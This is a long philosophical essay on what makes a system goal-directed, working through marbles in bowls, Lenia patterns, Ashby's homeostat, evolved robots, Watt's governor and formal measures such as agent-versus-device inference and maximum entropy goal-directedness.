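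Bedau tries several versions of the condition and finds that all fail. If a system needs only two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band independently of gravity. Most real pendulums would qualify for similar reasons. If a system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it qualifies. If the two restoring processes must also coordinate with each other, the condition excludes the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood.

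The version that best fits the goalkeeper requires the disturbance to be independent of the response. Taken literally, this excludes every working goal-directed system, because the response in such a system matches the disturbance. Nagel therefore made an exception for a match that the system itself produces. For example, the spread of the arms on Watt's governor can vary independently of the engine's speed until the governor is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that the marble's bowl is structure too, and that the marble no longer returns if the bowl shatters. I think his comparison is even stronger than he claims, because an overturned bowl would push the marble away, just as a reversed linkage would open the steam valve when the engine was already running too fast.

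Another version of this view requires a complicated causal link between disturbance and response. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its response to disturbance is very complicated, but it has no more of a goal than any other pendulum.

Bedau proposes that the behaviour must benefit something. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves just as it would in any other bowl, but here its movement is good for the creature and contributes to the goal of staying upright. If Bedau is right, evidence about how a system returns to a state cannot by itself establish that the system has a goal. A moth that circles a lamp until it burns is a problem for this view, because its flight looks more goal-directed than a marble's roll but does the moth no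 good. Bedau would probably have to reply that the same way of steering benefits moths in the dark.

These arguments all assume that we already know which systems have goals. Okasha points out that participants in the traditional debate treated judgements about which systems have goals as data, and treated goal-directedness as a natural kind. He doubts that they were entitled to do so.

### Energy and degrees

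Heylighen excludes the marble by requiring the attractor to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium. A marble stays at the bottom of a bowl without a supply of energy, whereas a cell needs energy to stay alive. But a candle flame also needs energy, and it recovers its shape after a puff of air. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) group flames and hurricanes with thermostats and cells as systems whose behaviour can be stable or recurrent, and they conclude that return to an attractor is too permissive a test for agency. Heylighen might accept some of these cases. He argues that suitable attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that these networks may be a model of the first goal-directed systems.

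The older version of the condition, on Principia Cybernetica Web, also wrongly excludes a thermostat in mild weather. It requires that the goal would not be an equilibrium without the system's intervention. But when the outside air is at 20 degrees, an unheated room settles at 20 anyway. A thermostat set to 20 would therefore have no goal until the air cooled in the evening, even though nothing inside it had changed.

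One can also accept the marble as a very weak case of optimisation. Flint describes a robot in the valley whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop a ball rolling on its own, but a capable robot would lift the ball over it. He sees a continuous range of systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions count any trajectory in a basin of attraction as optimising, and calls these cases "boring" because people mostly care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive.

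I find this more plausible than any sharp boundary, but robustness doesn't give a clear ranking. The robot makes the system harder for barriers to stop but more fragile in other ways, because a single wrong bit in the robot's memory can disable it. Flint's definition gives no way to weigh these effects against each other. Robustness can also give the wrong ranking. A newly hatched turtle on a beach full of gulls will probably not reach the water, while a marble almost always reaches the bottom of its bowl, but it would be strange to conclude that the turtle is less goal-directed than the marble.

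### Goals that a system never reaches

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the difficulty that some goals are never reached. A cat can wait for an hour at a mousehole with no mouse behind it. Its goal is to catch a mouse, but it does not approach that state in its actual surroundings, so the state isn't an attractor there.

The natural repair is to say that the cat would catch a mouse if one came out. Tugby (2024) argues that attempts to reduce goals to something simpler face difficulties much like those for dispositions such as fragility. A glass may be fragile and never break, and its fragility can't simply mean that it would break if dropped, because a fragile glass in thick packaging wouldn't. The cat's goal is similarly hard to define by what the cat would do, because it would also drink a saucer of cream if one appeared, and nobody thinks it is waiting for cream. Tugby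 explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a disposition or power that needs no reduction. This allows for goals that a creature never reaches, but an observer still has to find out which power the cat is exercising. Someone who tries to build a perpetual-motion machine would not succeed under any circumstances.

Broken systems are a worse problem, because they do settle. The room with the failed boiler returns to 8 degrees after a warm afternoon, so by the criteria of persistence and plasticity its goal is 8 degrees, even though the thermostat is still set to 20. Bedau makes the same point about defective systems in general.

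Many goals also end once an animal has reached them. A thirsty dog walks to its bowl, drinks and goes back to sleep. Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as transient attractors in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. That description fits the dog, and perhaps the cat that gives up, but it doesn't identify what the cat was waiting for.

### Patterns that turn away from what they cannot sense

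Lenia is a computer simulation in which some attractors move around. Its world is a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1, and opposite edges of the grid join. At each step, every cell takes a weighted average U of the values around it, and a fixed growth function G turns that average into growth or decay:

new value = old value + Δt · G(U)

Here Δt is the step size, and the program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. With suitable weights and growth functions, some clusters of active cells keep their shape as they travel across the grid.

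Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, took four of these patterns from an existing catalogue and made them blind to parts of the grid. Cells in a hidden region drop out of the average, and the visible cells count for proportionately more. They tested the patterns in ten environments, each with different hidden regions. Each pattern started at the centre, facing each of 360 directions once, and each run lasted 2,000 steps.

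A pattern that meets a hidden region can die out, grow without limit or turn into something else. Three of the four patterns nevertheless tended to turn away, although nobody designed the rules to produce avoidance. The Orbium, which survived longest on average, travels straight until the area its cells average over begins to include a hidden region, well before its body gets there. If the region is ahead on the right, it turns left, and more strongly as it gets closer. Another pattern sometimes collapses into a pulsating shape and re-emerges in the opposite direction, and a third often follows the edge of the region. The fourth usually dies.

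An observer might conclude that the three patterns aim to avoid what they can't sense. Cool and colleagues think the patterns' more fundamental goal is to preserve their form, because they recover it after a disturbance. The rules treat all directions alike, so a pattern is equally stable whichever way it faces, and nothing brings it back to its old heading. Different disturbances lead to the same form but different headings, which Cool and colleagues call partial equifinality.

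A second experiment supports this reading. Cool and colleagues placed a hidden three-by-three-cell patch at each active cell of each pattern in turn. A patch on the right generally turned the pattern left, and vice versa. Large turns happened only when the pattern recovered slowly and became badly distorted on the way. The patch positions that caused them were next to positions where the patch was fatal. In the fourth pattern, patches were fatal across most of the front, so it had little chance to turn. Avoidance therefore looks like a side effect of recovering from near destruction. Cool and colleagues accept that this doesn't explain why the patterns turn away from danger rather than towards it.

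Their measure of form is rather crude. They sort a pattern's cell values from highest to lowest and compare the list with a typical list for that pattern. This rightly ignores position and heading, but it also ignores how the cells are arranged, so it would count a scrambled pattern with the same values as recovered. They report that the measure reliably separates intact patterns from dead, exploded and transformed ones. The measure is good enough for counting survivors, but it gives weaker evidence that the patterns preserve their shape.

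Heylighen's account of attractors fits these patterns well, but his energy condition excludes them. Lenia has no variable that represents energy, so nothing in it can be far from thermodynamic equilibrium. The electricity that the computer uses doesn't count, because it would also use electricity to simulate a marble in a bowl. Cool and colleagues regard the exclusion as a fault in the condition. They suggest that the geometry of attractors and basins might place every system on one scale, from the marble in the bowl upwards, but they leave open whether geometry is enough.

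Partial equifinality may not be enough, since it is easy to find in simple systems. A marble in a ring-shaped gutter returns to the same depth after a slanting push but comes to rest at a different point on the ring. The Orbium's behaviour is far richer, but anyone who credits only the Orbium with a goal has to say which part of the difference matters. One candidate is its history, because people who search for Lenia patterns are looking for ones that last, although nobody designed the Orbium to avoid hidden regions.

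## The view that the goal lies in what selects the equilibrium

On this view, a system's goal is whatever some process tested for when it kept one equilibrium and rejected others. The history of the Lenia patterns therefore matters more than what they do now. Most such selection processes are too slow or too hidden to observe, but the homeostat, which Ross Ashby built in 1948, can carry one out in seconds.

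### The homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) describes four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. The unit converts this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position, and sends it to a coil beside every magnet, including its own. Each magnet pushes on all the others, and moves according to the sum of the pushes it receives.

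Every connection has a switch for the direction of the push and a dial for its strength. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre when someone displaces them. With others, every movement causes a larger one and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

Ashby could choose settings by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, and the connection values at each position came from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. A switch stays put while the unit's magnet is within about 45 degrees of the centre. If the magnet swings further, a relay closes, and the switch moves one position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it keeps changing its own parameters in this way until it reaches a stable arrangement.

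One of his recordings shows two units at work. A simplified pair of equations makes it easier to follow:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a·x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b·x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the magnets' distances from the centre, a is the effect of magnet 2 on magnet 1, and b is the effect of magnet 1 on magnet 2. Each magnet also pulls itself back towards the centre. The pair is stable if a times b is less than 1 and unstable if the product is greater than 1. The stepping switch in unit 1 controls a, and Ashby controls b by hand.

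This account of the recording uses invented values for a and b. At first a is 2 and b is −2, so their product is −4. Ashby pushes magnet 2, magnet 1 moves the same way, and both return to the centre. He then reverses his connection, which makes b 2 and the product 4. The slightest deviation now grows until magnet 1 passes 45 degrees and its switch moves on. The next value of a happens to be −1.5, so the product is −3 and the magnets return to the centre. When Ashby pushes magnet 2 again, magnet 1 moves the opposite way. He reverses his connection a second time, and this time the switch moves three times before the pair is stable.

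The switch stopped at −1.5 only because that was the first value that brought the magnets back. That value reversed a connection, so it looks as if the machine had detected which connection Ashby reversed and had reversed another to compensate, but a value of 0.3 would also have worked without reversing anything.

Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the plane's controls the wrong way round will increase every roll until the plane crashes. Its stored target of level flight doesn't help, because the device measures the error correctly but responds in the wrong direction. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed the limit, the homeostat would change its connections until it found some that levelled the plane.

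He also tried complications he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. While three units were running stably, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so they could only move together. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until the settings were stable with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, so the new settings depended on the fibre. It would be hard to describe this episode by naming a state to which the magnets return, because adding and removing the fibre changed whether they returned at all, but the test that a setting had to pass stayed the same throughout.

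### Two loops

Ezequiel Di Paolo's lecture slides on Ashby, *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (2006), separate two feedback loops in this design. An inner loop runs constantly between an organism's behaviour and its surroundings. The organism's *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, must stay within limits for it to survive. An outer loop runs from these variables to the parameters that govern the behaviour, and acts only when one of them leaves its limits.

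Ashby's main example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may dab at the fire, stalk it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, which keeps its skin at a comfortable temperature. These adjustments belong to the inner loop. In Ashby's theory, burns and chills act through an outer loop, changing the kitten's behaviour until it responds to the fire as the experienced cat does.

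Ashby admitted that direct evidence for anything like his stepping switches in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking". His closest match was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When grains of dye drift into its mouth, it bends aside, then briefly reverses the current that brings them, then contracts into its tube. If the grains keep coming, it eventually breaks loose and swims away. Like the homeostat, it changes its behaviour until the trouble stops, but it usually tries the responses in the same order, so evolution may already have set that order.

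An observer watching a settled homeostat cannot tell what its outer loop tests for. The relay responds only to whether a magnet is beyond 45 degrees, but the magnets return to the centre, so the observer would naturally take the centre to be the goal. If someone cut the wires to the stepping switches, the machine would behave exactly as before until a magnet next passed the limit.

The machine can develop a tendency to rest near the centre even though it never tests for this. A setting can pass the test while the magnets rest at 40 degrees or swing back and forth forever. But Ashby points out that small random knocks will eventually push the magnets over the limit in such a setting, and the machine will then replace it. Settings that keep the magnets well inside the limits survive the knocks. An equilibrium far from the limits may therefore be evidence of past knocks, and it doesn't show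 that anything is aiming at the middle.

Very different arrangements can pass the same test. In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle describes a small robot in which two homeostat units drive two motors. An outer loop draws new random connection weights if the light on the robot falls below a minimum or a motor gets stuck at its limit, and weights that last a full minute count as stable. Many of the stable solutions made the robot spin on the spot, which keeps the light constant. Another made it drive backwards around the lamp, completing an orbit about every 6.7 seconds. Battle calls the spinning solutions degenerate and contrasts them with "goal-seeking, dynamic stability", but the outer loop treats them alike. Separate rules also helped by moving the robot away from the lamp after a collision and bringing it back if it strayed too far.

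Di Paolo questions the word "essential". If an essential variable goes out of bounds and the animal doesn't die, in what sense was the variable essential? Ashby's answer is that the outer loop must act at narrower limits than the ones that kill. This solves the problem, but it means that what the loop tests for can differ from what keeps the animal alive. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who had been insensitive to pain from birth. She broke her elbow at the age of one without complaint, and her mother sometimes smelt burning and found her leaning against the hot stove. The damage was as dangerous to her as to any child, but it didn't set off the changes in behaviour that pain normally causes.

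### Why the search slows down

The homeostat's method takes far too long in large systems. Suppose each of 20 parts has an even chance of finding a suitable setting in any second. If all 20 must be suitable at the same moment, the average wait is 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. If the parts settle one after another and keep their settings, the average wait is 40 seconds, and if they all search independently, the slowest takes about six seconds. Ashby used this kind of calculation to show that a system of a thousand parts would never settle if all of them had to be suitable at once.

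In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle (2014) found the same tendency in a simulated robot. The robot took longer to reach equilibrium when units were added, and less time when connections between units were removed. The physical robot's two units have no direct connections and affect each other only by moving the robot.

The homeostat also loses its first settings when it adapts to a second environment. If the first environment returns, it has to start again and may end up with different settings. If the environment alternates between the two, the switches keep moving until they reach settings that work in both. The settings an observer finds in a settled homeostat may therefore reflect several past environments or only the latest.

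Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system must settle in parts, and cited an experiment on sea anemones. The experimenter gave an anemone pieces of meat and of filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on the same side of its mouth. It took in both for eight or ten trials and then began to reject the paper. When fed on the other side, it accepted the paper again until that side had learned too. If most animals learn piecemeal like this, it is a mistake to look for the one criterion that selected an animal's behaviour, because many local criteria selected different parts of it.

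### A preference spread over the whole robot

Researchers at the University of Sussex used the two loops to study how a robot could come to prefer one thing over another. Di Paolo had already evolved simulated robots that approach a light and whose neurons change their connections only when their activity is too high or too low. When he swapped the signals from the left and right sensors, a robot at first stopped approaching the light. Its neural activity became unstable, its connections changed, and eventually it approached the light again. The robot's outer loop tests only neural activity, so the light-seeking returned because evolution had favoured networks in which light-seeking and stable neural activity go together.

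Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) took the title of *Toward Spinozist Robotics* from Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives to persist in its own being. In a system like Ashby's, they interpret this as a tendency to stay in conditions where the system's organisation no longer changes. Their robot has two wheels and ten neurons, and it encounters two kinds of light, A and B. Four neurons receive signals from the light sensors, and two drive the wheels. Each of the other four has two ranges of firing rate, one for light A and one for light B, in which its incoming connections stay fixed. Outside these ranges, the connections change in a way that brings the firing rate back.

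Evolution rewarded robots for approaching the right light while their neurons fired in the matching range. Some trials had a single light. Others had both kinds, with one blinking, and the robot had to go to the steady one. A successful robot then faced 100 pairs of steady lights in succession, with nothing to indicate which to choose. After a detour on the first trial, it settled into long runs of visits to the same kind of light and changed its preference only four times.

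When Iizuka and Di Paolo stopped the connections from changing after the 20th or 50th pair, the robot kept the preference it had at that moment. Plasticity therefore seems necessary for changing a preference but not for keeping one. In another test, they removed light A while the robot was heading for it, leaving only light B. For most of the removal times they tried, the robot didn't go to B, although selection had favored robots that approached any light that appeared alone.

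The robot's surroundings also affected how often its preference changed. In further runs, it changed preference an average of 1.16 times per 100 pairs of lights, but only 0.25 times when each new pair appeared in the same position relative to its body. The strength of its preference also varied. At some points in its history, it would go to the same light in nearly any arrangement of the two, while at others its choice depended on where they were. Iizuka and Di Paolo conclude that the preference arises from neural activity, connections and movement together, and is not held in any one component of the robot.

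This counts against looking for a single stored setting, but it doesn't show that the preference has no internal basis. The frozen robot kept its preference, so its current connections and neural activity were enough to maintain that preference in those surroundings. The designers also chose the two ranges of firing rate in advance, and a further experiment could push the neurons from one range into the other to see whether the preference changes. The detailed analysis covers only one evolved robot, as its purpose was to show that such a preference is possible. The analysis is still evidence against identifying the robot's goal with its outer loop's criterion, because the loop doesn't change the connections when firing rates are in either range, whichever light the robot prefers.

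### What a thing was selected for

Philosophers have developed the selection view most fully as an account of biological function. In his 1973 paper *Functions*, Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) ties function to copying. On her account, a heart's proper function is whatever earlier hearts did that helps explain why hearts like them still exist.

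These accounts easily explain how a system can have a goal it never reaches. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, but sperm exist today because some earlier ones did. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. The accounts also imply that the marble in the bowl has no goal, since it doesn't owe its existence to earlier marbles rolling to the bottom.

The homeostat is a harder case. Its final setting is there because it keeps the magnets within limits, which seems to satisfy Wright's account. But the setting isn't a copy of earlier successful settings, so Millikan can't appeal to that kind of history. Christopher Boorse's objection to Wright suggests why copying might matter. He imagined a scientist who notices chlorine leaking from a hose and passes out from the gas before he can mend it. The leak continues because it knocked him out, but nobody would say that knocking him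 out is its function. A homeostat setting persists in a similar way, because it doesn't trigger its own replacement. A defender of Wright could reply that Ashby built the relay to reject bad settings, whereas nobody arranged the laboratory to preserve leaks. But then the homeostat's goal depends partly on Ashby's.

In animals, evolution takes Ashby's place. Ashby distinguished how a species acquires the ability to shiver from how a cold animal starts to shiver. Evolution also supplied the mechanisms by which animals learn, so on the selection view, the goal of a single habit could be to avoid pain, to stay alive or to leave descendants.

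Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* argues that an organism need not pursue the criterion that selected it. A liking for sugar and fat helped our ancestors find scarce calories. People still have it where calories are so plentiful that it harms them, and someone trying to leave as many descendants as possible would eat differently. People act on the tendencies they evolved, whether or not those tendencies still serve the function they were selected for. Similarly, the robot that ignored light B kept to a preference that evolution had made possible and failed at a task that evolution had rewarded.

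Yudkowsky's point is compatible with Wright's and Millikan's accounts. The function of a sweet tooth may still be to obtain nourishment, even in someone whose diet is making them ill. But anyone who uses that function to predict what that person will order for dessert will often be wrong.

### Testing which loop has the goal

An observer can decide between the two attributions by changing the situation so that the settled behaviour no longer meets the selection criterion. If the system then changes its behaviour until it meets the criterion again, and does so after different kinds of disruption, the observer can predict these changes from the criterion but not from the old behaviour. That is a good reason to attribute the goal to the system with its outer loop. If the old behaviour continues, the goal belongs to the settled system.

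Ashby discusses a rat that could have been used for such a test. It lived in a box with an electrified floor and could stop the shocks by pressing a pedal. At first it jumped, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal, but after about ten trials it usually went straight there. An experimenter could disconnect the pedal and add a lever elsewhere in the box that stops the shocks. If the rat soon gives up on the pedal and tries other things until the shocks stop, it is still using the criterion that selected the pressing, but if it keeps pressing the pedal indefinitely, it has only the habit.

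The criterion also needs testing. For the homeostat, one could lower the relay's limit from 45 to 20 degrees. A settled machine would carry on as before, but a push that moved a magnet to 30 degrees and held it there would now start a search. For the rat, one could numb its feet. If it stops looking for a way to end the current, the criterion was pain rather than electricity.

How well the selection criterion predicts behavior can depend on the time scale. A person's sweet tooth doesn't disappear when it becomes harmful, so evolution's criterion is little help in predicting what that person will eat, though it may help predict how a population will change over many generations. A trained network is in the same position as that person once its training, an outer loop whose criterion is reward, has stopped.

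Even an active outer loop has only a limited kind of goal. Ashby imagines a homeostat that controls a relay which, in one particular state, releases a powerful spring that drags the magnets away from the centre. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state. It can correct a departure from the limits only after the departure happens, whereas a system that could predict the departure might prevent it.

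Selection is also hard to separate from settling. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* quotes a later summary in which Ashby calls all isolated dynamic systems "selective", because they go towards states that resist change. The bibliography includes the objection that some chaotic systems never settle. If settling is enough for selection, then the marble selects the bottom of its bowl, and the view no longer excludes the marble. The homeostat, like the learning thermostat, follows one fixed rule if the observer counts its switch positions as part of its state. Its whole search is then just a longer way of settling.

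## The view that a goal is a description chosen by the observer

An observer can describe the homeostat as searching or as merely settling, and both descriptions predict the same movements. On the fourth view, saying that any system has a goal means choosing a way to describe it, and the choice is good if it helps the observer explain and predict what the system does.

### The intentional stance

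The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form. An observer can take what he calls the *physical stance* and predict a thing's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The observer can also take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

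*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the set temperature". The third example is a computer that plays a board game. Part of the go program AlphaGo is a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but it is easy to say that the network wants to win.

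Dennett holds that goals are real patterns, not fictions, because anyone who ignored them would miss predictions that other people can make. For example, someone who knows that a commuter wants to catch the 8.15 can predict that she will be on the platform in time, whether she walks, cycles or takes a taxi. In practice, nobody could get that prediction from the positions of her molecules. The prediction also doesn't depend on whether her brain stores the departure time in one place or on how she came to want that train.

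### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor, which closes the steam valve as the engine speeds up, is a useful test of this view because two very different descriptions fit it. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, start from the standard equations for this machine:

d²ψ/dt² = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) dψ/dt

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

The first equation describes the two arms that carry the governor's weights. Here ψ is their angle from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine's flywheel, and n is the gear ratio between the flywheel and the spindle. Rotation lifts the arms, gravity (g) pulls them down, and friction (b) damps their movement; l is the length of an arm and m the mass of the weight on its end. In the second equation, steam turns the flywheel with a torque of k cos ψ, the engine's load resists with a torque of G, and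 I is the flywheel's moment of inertia. At equilibrium,

cos ψ₀ = G/k and (nω₀)² = g/(l cos ψ₀)

If the load doubles, cos ψ₀ doubles too, and the engine settles at a speed about 29 per cent lower. Without the governor, and with the valve stuck in one position, the flywheel in this model would keep speeding up or slowing down for as long as the load differed from the torque of the steam. The governor therefore regulates the engine, but it does not restore the same speed under every load.

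In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that a system can regulate without representing anything. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) describes how van Gelder compared it with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, the device would measure the steam pressure, calculate the pressure change needed, work out how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Watt's governor has no such steps, because the flywheel, arms and valve continuously affect one another. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defended the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, which he treated as an open empirical hypothesis.

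Van Gelder and William Bechtel disagree about whether the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder objected that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the concept adds nothing. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel replies that these explanations use the idea without the word, because we understand why the governor works only when we see that the angle stands in for the speed in a form that can move a valve.

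Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't make one a representation of the other, and that even the correlation is imperfect because the arms take time to respond. Bechtel replies, as Hutson reports it, that the angle is more than a correlate because the valve uses it, and that a late angle still represents the speed, but inaccurately. Finally, Van Gelder argued that angle and speed influence each other too subtly for the ordinary concept of representation to apply. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing can't represent something it also interacts with. Hutson suspects that people resist the idea that the angle represents the speed because the arms close the valve by force, whereas a representation is supposed to carry information. He thinks we can separate the information from the force, since some quite different device could have done the same job.

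Bechtel's replies seem right about the current speed, but they leave the question of the goal open, because the angle, if it represents anything, represents how fast the wheel is turning now rather than how fast it ought to turn. The speed the engine settles at depends on the gears, the arms, the steam and the load. A defender of stored set points could say that the governor's dimensions represent a target, as the position of the float does in a toilet tank. But this target would be hard to state as a speed, because the engine settles at a different speed whenever the load changes.

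### The governor as a predictor

Baltieri and colleagues show that the same machine can also be described in terms of expectations. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing prediction error. An agent can revise its estimate of the world to fit what it senses, or act on the world until what it senses fits the estimate.

Suppose, then, that the governor senses the angle of its arms and has a model of what causes that angle. In the model, the sensed angle ψ is a hidden state of the engine plus some noise, and the hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a rate α, again with some noise. If μ is the estimate of the hidden state and μ′ the estimate of how fast it is changing, the quantity to minimise is, apart from a constant, half of

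π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²

The first term is the error about the sensed angle, and the second is the error about how the engine changes. The weights π_z and π_w are larger when the model assumes less noise. Baltieri and colleagues make α very large, so the estimate μ goes to ψ₀ almost at once and stays there. After that, only action can reduce the first error. The rule for the action a becomes

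da/dt = −c π_z(ψ − ψ₀)

where c is how much the action changes the angle. They then choose c = sin ψ₀ and π_z = k/I, which turns this rule into the ordinary equation for the flywheel's acceleration near equilibrium. We can therefore say that the governor expects its arms to be at ψ₀ and acts to make the expectation come true, and every movement we predict will be the one that mechanics predicts.

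Baltieri and colleagues call it a "category mistake" to search for a model inside the governor, because the noise terms and the size of α are the observer's assumptions. They say we might just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. In their view, virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, so such a description explains little. The angle ψ₀ is also questionable as a goal, because it comes from the load. The angle that the governor supposedly expects is exactly the one at which its arms would have settled anyway.

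Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish between being a model and having one. An outside observer can regard the governor as a model of its surroundings. The hypothesis that a system has a model needs more support, which can come from testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The active-inference description of the governor gives no such predictions near equilibrium, where its equation is the old one renamed. We can apply the same test to a description of a system's goal, or a weaker test of whether it gives the old predictions with less work.

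### When a goal shortens the description

One way to compare the lengths of two descriptions is to count the bits in each. Suppose a warehouse has 100 cells, each with doors to three others. In any cell, a robot can go through one of the doors or stay where it is, so it has four possible actions. An observer who describes the robot by a table must record one of these four actions for every cell, which takes log₂ 4, or 2, bits per cell.

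The other description gives the cell that the robot is trying to reach, and the observer works out the quickest way there. Specifying one cell out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however many cells the robot's actions are described for. If the robot always takes the quickest way, and there is only one quickest way from each cell, the two descriptions predict the same actions. The table is shorter for up to three cells, where it takes 6 bits, but the fourth cell brings it to 8 bits and the goal is shorter from then on. A table for the whole warehouse takes 200 bits, compared with 6.6 for the goal.

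If the observer has only ever seen the robot parked in one cell, the table needs a single entry, "stay", which takes 2 bits. Another week of watching adds nothing to it. Specifying the goal still takes 6.6 bits. A system seen only at rest therefore gives no support for ascribing a goal, however long it stays there. To find support, the observer has to carry the robot to other cells and see what it does.

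The figure of four cells assumes that the observer already has the map and the method of finding routes. If describing that method took another 50 bits, the goal would become the shorter description only at the 29th cell. If the observer already had the method and only ten destinations were plausible, naming one would take 3.3 bits, and two cells would be enough. A single short rule would describe a robot that always took the left-hand door, so the observer would need neither a table nor a goal.

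### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimises. If both descriptions are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

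They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts and more than 10¹⁴ possible tables. An agent heads for one of the four balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. The method averages over all the tables for the device and over the goals and error rates for the agent, so neither description is judged only by its best-fitting version.

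Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that one kind of description assigned to the triangle's moves. A lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
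| Changed from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle's direct trip to the magenta balloon was more than 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counted as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device was unlikely to get there by accident.

The other results depend heavily on the two sets of candidates. When the triangle changed balloons, the agent description won only because Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to change its mind. With one fixed goal it scored 92.1, and the device would have won easily. The only goals they allowed were balloons, so they never tested the description of the wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls, which they say one might be tempted to use. The random walk was classified as a device with a probability of 0.92, although both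 descriptions fit poorly. Treating all four moves as equally likely at every step would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

Orseau and colleagues also consider much larger sets of candidates, including every program that a computer could run, with shorter programs more probable. A device can then contain its own method for finding routes. Describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that method to the description, so an observer who watches for long enough loses little by never mentioning goals. If the observer also penalises programs that take a long time to run, everything may look like an agent, because the penalty counts the time devices spend planning but not the time agents do. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This is a reasonable correction, but it is the observer's choice and cannot be derived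 from the system's behaviour.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system is goal-directed instead of sorting systems into two kinds. They start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to the extent that it predicts behaviour. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number. But "it pursues U" doesn't say how well the system pursues U, so they consider every level of success. For each one, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy π is then

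MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/N) ) ]

π* ranges over those most random policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action taken, s is what the system could observe, and N is the number of available actions. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The formula measures how much better the best version of the goal predicts the system's actions than guessing would.

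A mouse that sees cheese on its left or right might go towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best π* also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is −0.50. An even guess between left and right gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

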